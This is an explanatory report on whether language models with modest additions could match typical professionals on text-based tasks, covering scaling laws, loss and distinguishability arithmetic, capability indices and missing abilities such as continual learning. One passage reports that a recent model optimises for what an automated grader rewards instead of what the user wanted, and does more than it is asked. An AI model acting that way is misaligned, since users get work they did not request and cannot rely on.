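# Whether large language models with a few added components could reach human-level performance on text-based tasks

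## What the claim says and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do programs that write software or search the web for users. Researchers disagree about how capable such models can become. One much-discussed claim is that language models, perhaps with a few added components, could do most tasks that a person can do through a text interface about as well as people do them.

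The idea goes back at least to 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. The essay *Building AGI Using Language Models* conceded that GPT-3 could not remember past exchanges or pursue goals, but distinguished it from chess programs because language carries so much information about the world. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for a system that matches people across a wide range of mental work. A critic's essay from the same period, *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, described a common belief that AGI would come from scaling up language models "combined with some relatively minor additions". The claim in this report is narrower than either essay's subject because it covers only text-based tasks.

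### Which work counts

A text interface is any channel in which a person works by reading and writing text, such as chat, email, documents, code, or a command line, where one types instructions to a computer. Through one, a person can write a report, build a program, research a question, advise a client or run a company's servers. The claim does not cover driving, nursing or handling objects.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, draws a similar boundary in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), where he asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. The jobs he gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 show how wide that range is. The model wrote six games for a tiny keyboard that had no public instructions. It planned a business, screening 22 ideas and reading the public agendas of 201 local governments. It also rebuilt a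 notoriously hard 1941 literature course as a website and studied what happens to company registrations when the filing fee changes. Mollick leaves out dealing with other people, but the text claim includes some of that, because much advice and negotiation happens by email.

He also points out that in most jobs "using a computer" is one task among many, so a claim about tasks is weaker than a claim about jobs. The two claims differ even when the whole job is text. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, let language models of late 2025 do the primary drafting of a report on AI forecasting. The human researchers set the direction, checked the facts and corrected the citations, a few of which pointed to papers that did not exist. Someone who graded the drafting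 alone might have called it professional work, but nobody could have relied on the report without the researchers' contributions.

### How well, how much of it, and for how long

"Human level" has at least three readings in the literature, and they set very different bars.

The lowest standard compares AI systems with ordinary adults. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose comparing them with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, on the same tasks and with the same tools. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) likewise require the abilities that well-educated people often have, excluding specialised professional know-how. Other scales compare systems with people who have the relevant skill. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, cites one on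 which "expert" performance begins at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Some of the forecasters whom Sarma and colleagues survey set the highest standard, requiring a system to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

The choice of yardstick hardly matters for reading a short letter, but it matters a great deal for drafting a patent application. The median adult cannot draft one at all, so beating the median adult shows very little. The typical professional is a more sensible yardstick for paid text work, so in this report "human level" means doing a task as well as a typical professional in that line of work. Even this standard is demanding when applied to many lines of work together, because no single person is a competent tax adviser, translator and systems programmer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts human-expert performance across a broad set of tasks as arguably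 a form of superintelligence.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks. It concludes that human level is a sociological comparison and cannot define general intelligence. That seems right about definitions of intelligence, but the claim about text doesn't depend on one. For example, one can hire twenty translators, give them and the machine the same contract to translate, and ask other translators to grade the results blind. The answer will hold for that task and those translators, and the claim needs only an answer of this kind for each task.

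"Most tasks" is harder to define. OpenAI's founding charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues note that this wording settles neither which tasks qualify nor what "most" means. Tasks can be counted by number, by the hours people spend on them, or by the wages paid for them. Suppose a firm's text work consists of ten kinds of task. Nine take an hour a week each. The tenth takes 31 hours, and the people who do it earn three times as much per hour. A system that can do only the nine small tasks does 90 per cent of the work by number, 22.5 per cent by hours and about 9 per cent by wages. Counting by number also depends on how finely the work is divided, so it is the easiest measure to inflate.

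Tasks also differ in length. Answering a customer's question takes a minute, while migrating a company's accounts to a new system may take months, and decisions made in the first week can cause trouble in the tenth. A system could match professionals on every hour-long task and still be useless for the migration. Researchers measure this with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Time horizons at 50 per cent and 99 per cent success measure very different levels of reliability.

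### How the systems work

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one a number. For example, "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". The model receives these numbers instead of letters, so some detail is lost. Burnell and colleagues take the models' difficulties with spelling as a sign of this loss.

The tokens then go into a neural network, a long series of calculations that depend on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, in proportions the network calculates from the text. Another operation then transforms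 each list separately. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a sentence, the software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Pretraining gives the weights their values. The model receives text from the training collection and predicts each next token, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that the token which really came next would have had a higher probability. The quantity that falls in the process is the loss. For a text of N tokens it is

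L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives the right token a probability of one quarter every time, its loss is log 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is 4: the model is as unsure as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so conversations with users don't change them. Any information that isn't in the weights must fit in the model's context window, the longest stretch of text it can process at once. A model can pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples in the window, which researchers call in-context learning, but the weights don't retain what it learned. The essay *Language models are nearly AGIs but we don't notice it* compares the window to short-term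 memory and the training to long-term memory. People constantly move information from short-term to long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or in context.

Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text, which is not quite the same as solving problems. Two later techniques made models better at solving problems. The first is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so the model can spread a long calculation over many passes through the network. The second is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and a person, another model, or a program that checks the answer scores the attempts. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

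Finally, the model needs ordinary software, called a harness, to connect it to the world. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes this as an equation: agentic LLM = LLM + harness. The network itself only produces tokens, and the harness acts on them. When a user asks for a repair to a faulty program, for example, the harness puts the request into the context window with a description of the available tools. The model writes a command, such as one that runs the program's tests. The harness recognises the command, runs it and pastes the result back into the window, where the model reads the error message and writes its next command. The loop continues until the tests pass or the harness stops it. If the window fills up, the harness can shorten the record or save notes to a file.

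### What may count as a modest addition

A developer who finds a language model wanting can change the network, change its training, or change the software around it.

One change to the network is to run the same transformer layers several times before producing a token. Continual learning would instead change training, so that the model kept gaining lasting skill or knowledge from its work after release without losing what it knew before. *Language models are nearly AGIs but we don't notice it* described a hypothetical system of this kind some years ago, a large language model that keeps adding to its long-term memory as it runs. The simplest addition to the software around the model is a file in which the harness keeps notes between sessions. This is a rough substitute for the memory that GPT-3 lacked, and it requires no change to the weights.

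Whether any of these additions is "modest" depends on its kind. A programmer can write the notes file in an afternoon, try it on an existing model and remove it the next day. A change to the network may take only a few lines of code but require the developer to repeat all of pretraining, at great expense, to find out whether it helped. Continual learning takes one sentence to describe and could leave the transformer unchanged, but no one can call it modest until someone knows how to do it well. People who agree on every fact about a proposed addition can therefore disagree on whether it is modest, if one considers the code, another the cost and a third the research still to do.

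Changes to the software also raise the question of how much credit the language model deserves. If a harness passes every chess position to a chess engine, the combined system plays superbly but the language model has done almost nothing. Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from its tools, though they admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Smart and Clowes (2026), in *Building AGI One Word at a Time*, see less of a problem because they think general intelligence rests on the capacity to build external mechanisms and benefit from them. Their view has some merit, since a model that notices it needs a calculator, writes one and uses it correctly deserves more credit than one whose developers built the calculator in. How much of today's performance comes from the added parts has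 to be measured.

### Three views, and a fourth group

On the sufficiency view, continuing to improve today's models and training methods will be enough to reach human-level performance on text-based tasks. More computing power, better data, more reinforcement learning and better harnesses will close the remaining gaps.

On the missing-parts view, language models are the right base but lack a few identifiable abilities, usually illustrated by continual learning. They would reach human-level performance on text-based tasks once researchers found the components that provide these abilities, which might take one year or twenty.

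The different-system view holds that human-level performance requires a system built or trained on different principles from a language model, such as one that learns how the world behaves by observing it. A language model might be part of that system, but adding components to a language model will not be enough.

Sarma and colleagues put the second and third views into one camp, the "paradigm shift advocates". That may be adequate for forecasting dates, but the two views have to be kept separate when discussing the claim about text, because the claim is compatible with the missing-parts view but not with the different-system view.

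Some people think language models have already reached human-level performance, though they often mean a different level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models (Musser, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, 2026). By AGI he means generality, because those models could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, even if they did many of them badly. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the public to "the AGI era". Bauschard, in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), reads this as a historical claim rather than a test result.

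The debate intensified in November, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Inc. Russia, a specialist at MIT had completed a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, and the main ones succeeded, though the institute that offers a prize for the proof had not yet recognised it. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, a leading critic of language models, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). Neither man addressed the claim about text-based tasks, because the proof, if it stands, surpasses the best experts on only one task, and driving is not text-based. Alexandr Wang,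 Meta's chief AI officer, addressed it more directly when he wrote that the remaining gaps are no longer in intelligence but in "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, *Superintelligence is arriving*, 2026). This is a confident version of the sufficiency view, though it concedes that gaps remain.

Mollick tried a recent model on a range of computer work, and his answer is "almost". On a first read, he thought the model's study of filing fees was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything, and no human had fully checked the results. This is one person's judgement of a handful of projects, but they are at least the kind of work the claim is about.

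## The case that today's models and training methods are enough

People who think today's models and training methods are enough often start from what a model must learn to predict the next token well. Leo Gao set out the argument in 2020 in *Building AGI Using Language Models*. A model can lower its loss only by predicting text better, so training pushes it towards whatever helps prediction. Early on, the largest gains come from spelling and grammar. Once the model makes few mistakes in those, further gains have to come from staying on topic, then from being consistent, and eventually from knowing how people behave and how the world works. For example, a model that keeps track of who had the key in a detective story will predict the last chapter better than one that doesn't.

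The loss can't fall to zero, because even someone who knew everything about the writer of an email couldn't be sure whether it would open with "Hi" or "Hello". The unpredictability that remains for an ideal predictor is the entropy of text. Gao argues that a model whose loss reached the entropy would write text that no one could tell from human writing. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, use a standard identity that makes this exact:

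L = H(p) + D(p‖q).

Here p stands for the probabilities with which people produce text, q for the model's probabilities, and H(p) for the entropy of p. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p.

So the argument is sound for a perfect predictor. Real models only come close to perfect prediction, and Gao admitted that nobody knew how close they had to get. He thought the assumption most likely to be wrong was that larger models would model the world better.

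### How loss falls with scale

The evidence that loss keeps falling comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs. The best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss per token, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and unlimited text, and the paper identifies it with the entropy of text. The second term is the extra loss from having limited weights, and the third is the extra loss from having limited training text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

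Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, as the original researchers later confirmed. The corrected law is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected law predicts a loss about 0.16 above the floor of 1.82, with the excess split almost evenly between the terms for model size and training data.

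Because the exponents are small, halving the second term takes about 7.3 times as many weights, and halving the third takes about 6.7 times as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving the excess takes about 49 times as much compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* treats such exponents as a sign of poor returns, while AI companies tend to treat them as a success. Both descriptions are accurate, and the sufficiency view depends only on someone being able to keep paying for these increases.

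The case also depends on lower loss making models better at tasks. This was tested by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an older model that used the same amount of compute but had four times as many weights and was trained on much less text. Chinchilla predicted text better and averaged 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 per cent. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

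It is less clear how reliable the law is beyond the range of its data. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms that a model's weights and training text should grow in proportion, but with a much wider margin of error than the original paper gave. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the law's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted run widens. This matters because the important extrapolations cover many orders of magnitude.

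### What a given excess of loss means

An excess of 0.16 per token means little to most people. Barnett and Besiroglu turn it into a length of text. Imagine a judge who must decide whether a person or a model wrote a passage, and who knows the exact probability that each would give to every token. The judge starts at even odds and reads one token at a time. If the person was twice as likely as the model to write a token, the odds in favour of the person double. When a person did write the passage, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by the excess loss with each token. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge therefore needs about

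n ≈ ln(100) / (L − E)

tokens. Since ln(100) is about 4.6, an excess of 0.01 gives 460 tokens, or a little under 400 words. Halving the excess to 0.005 doubles the length to 920 tokens. For Chinchilla's 0.16 the answer is 29 tokens, about a sentence or two.

Human judges are much slower than this ideal one. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, roughly estimated the difference using an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They guessed correctly 60 to 70 per cent of the time, which Liu calculates to mean that people need 5 to 14 times as many tokens as the ideal judge. Staff at the research organisation Epoch had guessed about 10 to 290 times as many. If the factor is 10, an excess of 0.01 would keep a human judge unsure for 4,600 tokens, about the length of a short scientific paper.

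A serious weakness of the calculation is that nobody knows the floor. The original fit put E at 1.69 and the corrected one at 1.82, a difference twelve times the excess of 0.01 in the example. Liu compares the original figure with other estimates of the entropy of English, made by asking people to guess the next letter or by compressing large files. Most of those estimates are near 0.8 bits per character, while the original fit implies 0.54. E is the value that one family of networks seems to approach on one collection of text. It may not be the entropy of text, and a better design might go lower. The formula is useful for seeing how length grows as the excess shrinks, but it can't measure how far a particular model is from human writing.

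A model also doesn't have to be indistinguishable from people to be good at a job. Barnett and Besiroglu point to a program that plays Go very well but quite unlike a human. They therefore treat the compute needed for perfect imitation as an upper limit on the compute needed for competence. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* repeats that this is not a forecast of how developers will train such systems.

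### Easy words, imitation and the supply of text

One objection to the prediction argument is that average loss mostly reflects easy words. Suppose the conclusion of a 1,000-token legal memo depends on a single "not". A competent lawyer would always include it, while the model gives it a probability of one half but otherwise writes exactly as the lawyer does. The model would get about half its memos wrong, yet this flaw would add only ln(2), or 0.69, to the loss at that token, which is 0.0007 per token over the whole memo. An ideal judge would need to read six or seven of the lawyer's memos to conclude, at odds of 100 to 1, that the model hadn't written them.

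Gao replies that a model that already predicts the easy words almost perfectly can improve only on the hard ones, so later reductions in loss are worth more than earlier ones of the same size. He shows how small these reductions can be with the example of people who generate several samples and show only the best. If the best of eight samples, each 300 tokens long, is good enough, the model needs to improve by only about 0.01 bits per token to write that well routinely. This is a persuasive reason to expect models to keep improving as loss falls, but it doesn't guarantee that the next reduction will come from better predicting the "not" in the memo, and Chinchilla's results in formal logic suggest that it may come from other words. Reinforcement learning deals with the problem more directly, because a grader can mark the whole memo wrong for that one word.

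Another objection is that a model trained to imitate people should get no better than the people it imitates. This has less force against the claim about text-based tasks, because matching a typical professional would be enough, but it matters if the ceiling is the average internet writer. However, predicting text is a different task from writing it, because a single model has to predict what tax advisers, translators and programmers write as well as what the average writer does. In Patel (2023), *Will scaling work?*, a debate between an invented Believer and an invented Skeptic, the Skeptic concedes that models already predict the next token better than people do, so human ability did not limit how accurately they could predict text.

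The Skeptic does not think this settles much, because he thinks the training process does the compressing and the model merely holds the result, just as a person today knows more biology than Plato without being cleverer. The Believer answers that good compression requires understanding. For example, he says, a model must understand the gene-centred view of evolution to predict how an argument in *The Selfish Gene* continues. He adds that training on code makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language, which is hard to explain if they only store phrases.

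Reinforcement learning also makes models less dependent on human writing, since it rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have written them. The Believer expected that a model that solved a hard problem once in a hundred attempts could learn from that success until it solved the problem most of the time, and then move on to harder ones. In 2023 the Skeptic could reply that no one had shown reinforcement learning to increase a model's underlying abilities. The mathematical results of 2026 make that reply much harder to defend, at least for problems whose answers a program or an expert can check.

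The third difficulty is the supply of text. Under the scaling law, models need more text as well as more weights, and the Skeptic calculated that an AI able to do research would need 100,000 times more text than seemed to exist. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whom Patel counts among the early believers in scaling, had told him, "My guess is that this will not be a blocker." Amodei mentioned other ways to find or generate data but gave no details. Patel himself thought that almost everything depended on whether models could learn from material they had generated themselves. He estimated a 70 per cent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would produce AGI by 2040.

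### The estimate of 10^35 operations

The Skeptic based his claim of a text shortage on an estimate of compute. He said that training an AI reliable and clever enough to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Patel explains in a footnote that this is the compute at which a scaled-up model could write a text the length of a scientific manuscript that readers couldn't tell from human writing. The figure comes from the distinguishing-length calculation.

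Liu assumed that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the original scaling law, that would let it pass as human for about 150 words. A paper of 4,000 words is 27 times longer, so the excess loss has to be 27 times smaller. That takes about two billion times GPT-4's compute, or roughly 4 × 10^34 FLOP. Liu estimated that this would cost 200 years of the world's economic output and concluded that the first AGI would not be a scaled-up GPT.

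The estimate is very sensitive to the fitted constants. Putting the corrected constants into the same calculation, with the same human judge and paper length, gives about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a few hundred times less. A forecast that changes this much when a curve fit is corrected is too unreliable to guide anyone's plans. Even the lower figure is far out of reach. It would require about 13,000 times as much text as Chinchilla's training used, and 200,000 times as much computation as a run of 10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 specialised AI chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total.

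No one has published a compute estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't tell how much of their progress came from larger pretraining runs. But the Skeptic's figure of 10^35 FLOP is a hundred million times the compute of the run that *Transformer* describes, and almost certainly no developer has come near it. OpenAI's models have started to produce what its chief scientist calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If research of that kind counts as the ability the Skeptic had in mind, he was wrong to treat that much compute as a requirement.

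This neither refutes the calculation nor confirms everything the Believer said. The calculation gave an upper limit for a model that learned by imitation alone, whereas today's systems also reason at length, use tools and learn by reinforcement, and no one requires their papers to pass as human. The Believer expected further gains from both scaling up and learning on generated material, and without compute figures nobody can tell how much each contributed.

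### What the trends show

Many people who think today's models and training methods are enough rely more on recent progress than on theory. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* page now lists a best score of 173. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the rate of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's measurements of time horizons show a smaller acceleration later that year.

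These gains came from improving existing methods, as the sufficiency view predicts. Models without the reasoning step advanced by only 6 points a year over the same period, so pretraining alone would have produced a much slower trend. In 2020 one could fairly have called reasoning and reinforcement learning missing parts. They now count as "today's methods", but a supporter of the missing-parts view can point out that performance rose because researchers found new parts to add.

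The index also has the limits of the benchmarks behind it, which favour tasks with answers that someone can mark. A steady rise in the index is therefore weak evidence of when a model could take over work such as an accountant's correspondence.

In November 2026 OpenAI released figures that bear on the prediction argument. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's models after pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76. A score of 0.99 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 to choosing among 2.1. Pachocki expects further large changes in ability at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't claim to know what they will be.

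The series seems to support Gao, because a modest fall in loss went with abilities that earlier models lacked. But in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Progress at OpenAI in those years therefore came almost entirely from training after pretraining, and the loss began to fall again only with GPT-5.3. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering the loss. So the loss, which is central to the prediction argument, hardly changed at OpenAI during most of the period when the Capabilities Index was rising fastest.

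It is also hard to tell whether the later fall in loss caused the mathematical results. OpenAI was improving its reinforcement learning at the same time, and nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The measurements come from OpenAI's own code, so they may not hold for letters or legal memos. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. He also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz himself doubts this. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

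OpenAI says it doesn't know the entropy floor of its code, so the number of tokens a judge would need to identify the model is also uncertain. If the floor were 0.6, the model at 0.76 would have an excess of 0.16, and an ideal judge could identify it within 29 tokens. If the floor were 0.7, the excess would be 0.06 and the judge would need 77 tokens.

A better test would compare models from different companies. Microsoft reports that its MAI-2 Base model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, split into tokens in the same way, which is close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If the two models still differed widely in ability after equally good further training, loss would be a poor guide to what a model can become. If they had similar abilities, that would support Gao's argument in a way that a single company's history can't.

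### Whether the models are already there

Some people think today's models have already reached human level. The best argument for this view is that critics ask more of a model than of any person, since no one says a lawyer lacks general intelligence because she can't write code. By the standard applied to people, a model that can attempt legal work, coding and many other jobs, and do some of them very well, would already count as generally intelligent. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said when GPT-6.2 Astra was released that it "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains".

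Excellence in some domains does not establish human-level performance in others, however. In his review of the same model, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, also on thezvi, Mowshowitz finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. It is good at producing what an automated grader would reward, which may not be what the user had in mind, and it tends to do more than it is asked to. Most of the reactions he collected were negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

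Users formed these impressions in the first days after a release, and better training may fix the fault quickly. It is still a fault in the work, because a consultant who solves a problem the client didn't have, however brilliantly, has not done the job. It also counts against measuring progress by loss alone, since Mowshowitz describes the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap in pretraining but still uses Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his own work.

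## The case that a few parts are still missing

A human consultant who solves the wrong problem usually hears about it from the client and does better next time. According to the missing-parts view, language models lack this ability to learn on the job, and perhaps a few other abilities, and more of the same training won't provide them.

### The employee who never learns

The best-known version of the argument comes from Patel (2025), who had spent over a hundred hours trying to make language models useful in producing his interview podcast. They tidied transcripts, picked out passages to post online and drafted essays with him. He rated them 5 out of 10 at these short tasks, which begin and end in text, but the bigger problem was that they did not improve. He went on hiring people because his human editors had become very good by noticing small things about his taste and his audience, whereas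 nothing he told a model changed how it did the job the following week.

The models did improve within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but once he rewrote them, it began to make good suggestions for the next ones. That improvement was lost when the session ended. A harness can save a summary, but summaries leave things out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often undid an improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary didn't record the reason for it.

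Patel doubts that better notes would solve the problem. He imagines a saxophone student who plays once, fails, and leaves written advice for the next student, who has also never played. He returned to the example in August 2026 in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* and concluded that even an endless line of such students would never produce one who played well on the first attempt.

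The comparison is a little unfair to the models. Playing the saxophone depends on muscle control that nobody can describe, but an employee can easily write down that a client hates jargon. A model also isn't a beginner, and the harness can save corrected drafts as well as advice. The comparison works better for taste, since an editor may know which of two jokes to cut without being able to say why. It is an open question how much text work depends on that kind of knowledge.

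Patel (2025) notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies pay to train models in individual skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this money is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. This argument is too simple, because a company that doesn't know when such learning will arrive has good reason to sell models trained in specific skills in the meantime.

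His other example is more persuasive. A biologist told him that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher at the table answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel replies that nobody would build a training pipeline for one laboratory's slides and then another for its next small task. Workers are valuable because their employers don't have to build a pipeline for each task.

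In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032. He also thought that if progress stopped that day, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

### What the developers say

Some leading developers hold similar views. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He thinks they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the same month that AGI was possible within five years. That timeline fits both the sufficiency view and the missing-parts view.

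Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away and that the remaining problems were "tractable" but difficult. His position is close to the missing-parts view, and it shows that someone can hold that view without expecting AGI soon.

### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* measures what a system is missing by scoring it on ten broad abilities. Each is worth up to 10 points, so a system that matches a well-educated adult on all of them scores 100. The paper bases these abilities on a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed by studying which mental abilities vary together in people's test results.

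| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
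| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one has just learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The paper divides each ability into narrower ones. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, working out what other people know or believe 2, planning 1, and adapting to unstated rules 1. GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and 1 on adapting. The paper describes the tasks with examples, and anyone can judge by hand whether a system can do them. The lack of a fixed set of questions makes the test harder to train for, but the scores depend on the judge.

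The storage tests measure whether a model remembers things from an earlier day, such as how the user's draft novel ended or which balance sheet format the team agreed on that week. Both models scored zero on every part, because an earlier day's conversation is in neither their frozen weights nor their context window. On the retrieval tests, which cover knowledge already in the weights, both models scored 4 out of 6 for fluency and 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts. One test question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

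GPT-5's total score of 57 understates how well it does with text. Excluding sight, hearing, and the parts of working memory and speed that involve neither text nor numbers leaves 65 possible points. GPT-4 scores 27 of these (42 per cent) and GPT-5 scores 45 (69 per cent). Of the 20 points that GPT-5 lacks, memory storage accounts for 10 and memory retrieval for 6. This calculation is rough because some of the remaining tests use pictures or films, but it supports the idea that most of GPT-5's shortfall on text tasks is in memory.

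The definition's official website still showed only these two models in August 2026. In spring 2026, Todd guessed in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4 with a harness would score higher, especially on memory, but would not reach 100. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* assessed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 by the consultancy's own criteria: learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It passed the model on learning because the model taught itself to play unfamiliar puzzle games, but noted that "the learning dies with the run". On this assessment, a model released a year after GPT-5 still had the same gap.

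Adding up points also lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn 9 points for speed while remembering nothing between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore also calculates geometric means, which multiply the scores and take a root. A system that scores 90 per cent on nine abilities and 1 per cent on storage has an ordinary average of 81 but a geometric mean of 57. Raising its storage score to 90 adds 9 points to the ordinary average and 33 to the geometric mean.

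Patel expects the value of models to jump by something like this larger amount once they can learn on the job. Whether he is right depends on the work. Answering unrelated questions requires little memory of earlier ones, but managing a client's affairs for a year requires memory for almost everything. The geometric mean can also understate a model's ability on text. It cuts GPT-5's working memory score from 44 per cent to 2, largely because the model scored zero on sounds, which are irrelevant to text-based tasks.

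### Which items recur

Todd thought models were worse than almost anyone at projects lasting more than a couple of days, at dealing with people who try to cheat them, and at knowing how confident to be. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) survey the research in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* and list five gaps: keeping and revising an internal state, pursuing goals, monitoring oneself, interacting with an environment, and learning.

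| Missing or weak ability | Who lists it |
|---|---|
| Lasting memory or learning from experience | Patel, Vinyals, *A Definition of AGI*, Todd, Akinrele and colleagues, Forrester |
| Knowing what one doesn't know | *A Definition of AGI*, Todd, Akinrele and colleagues |
| Pursuing a goal over days or longer | Todd, Akinrele and colleagues |
| Working with or against other people | Todd, Forrester |
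| Original research | Vinyals, Todd |
| Seeing and navigating | *A Definition of AGI*, Todd |

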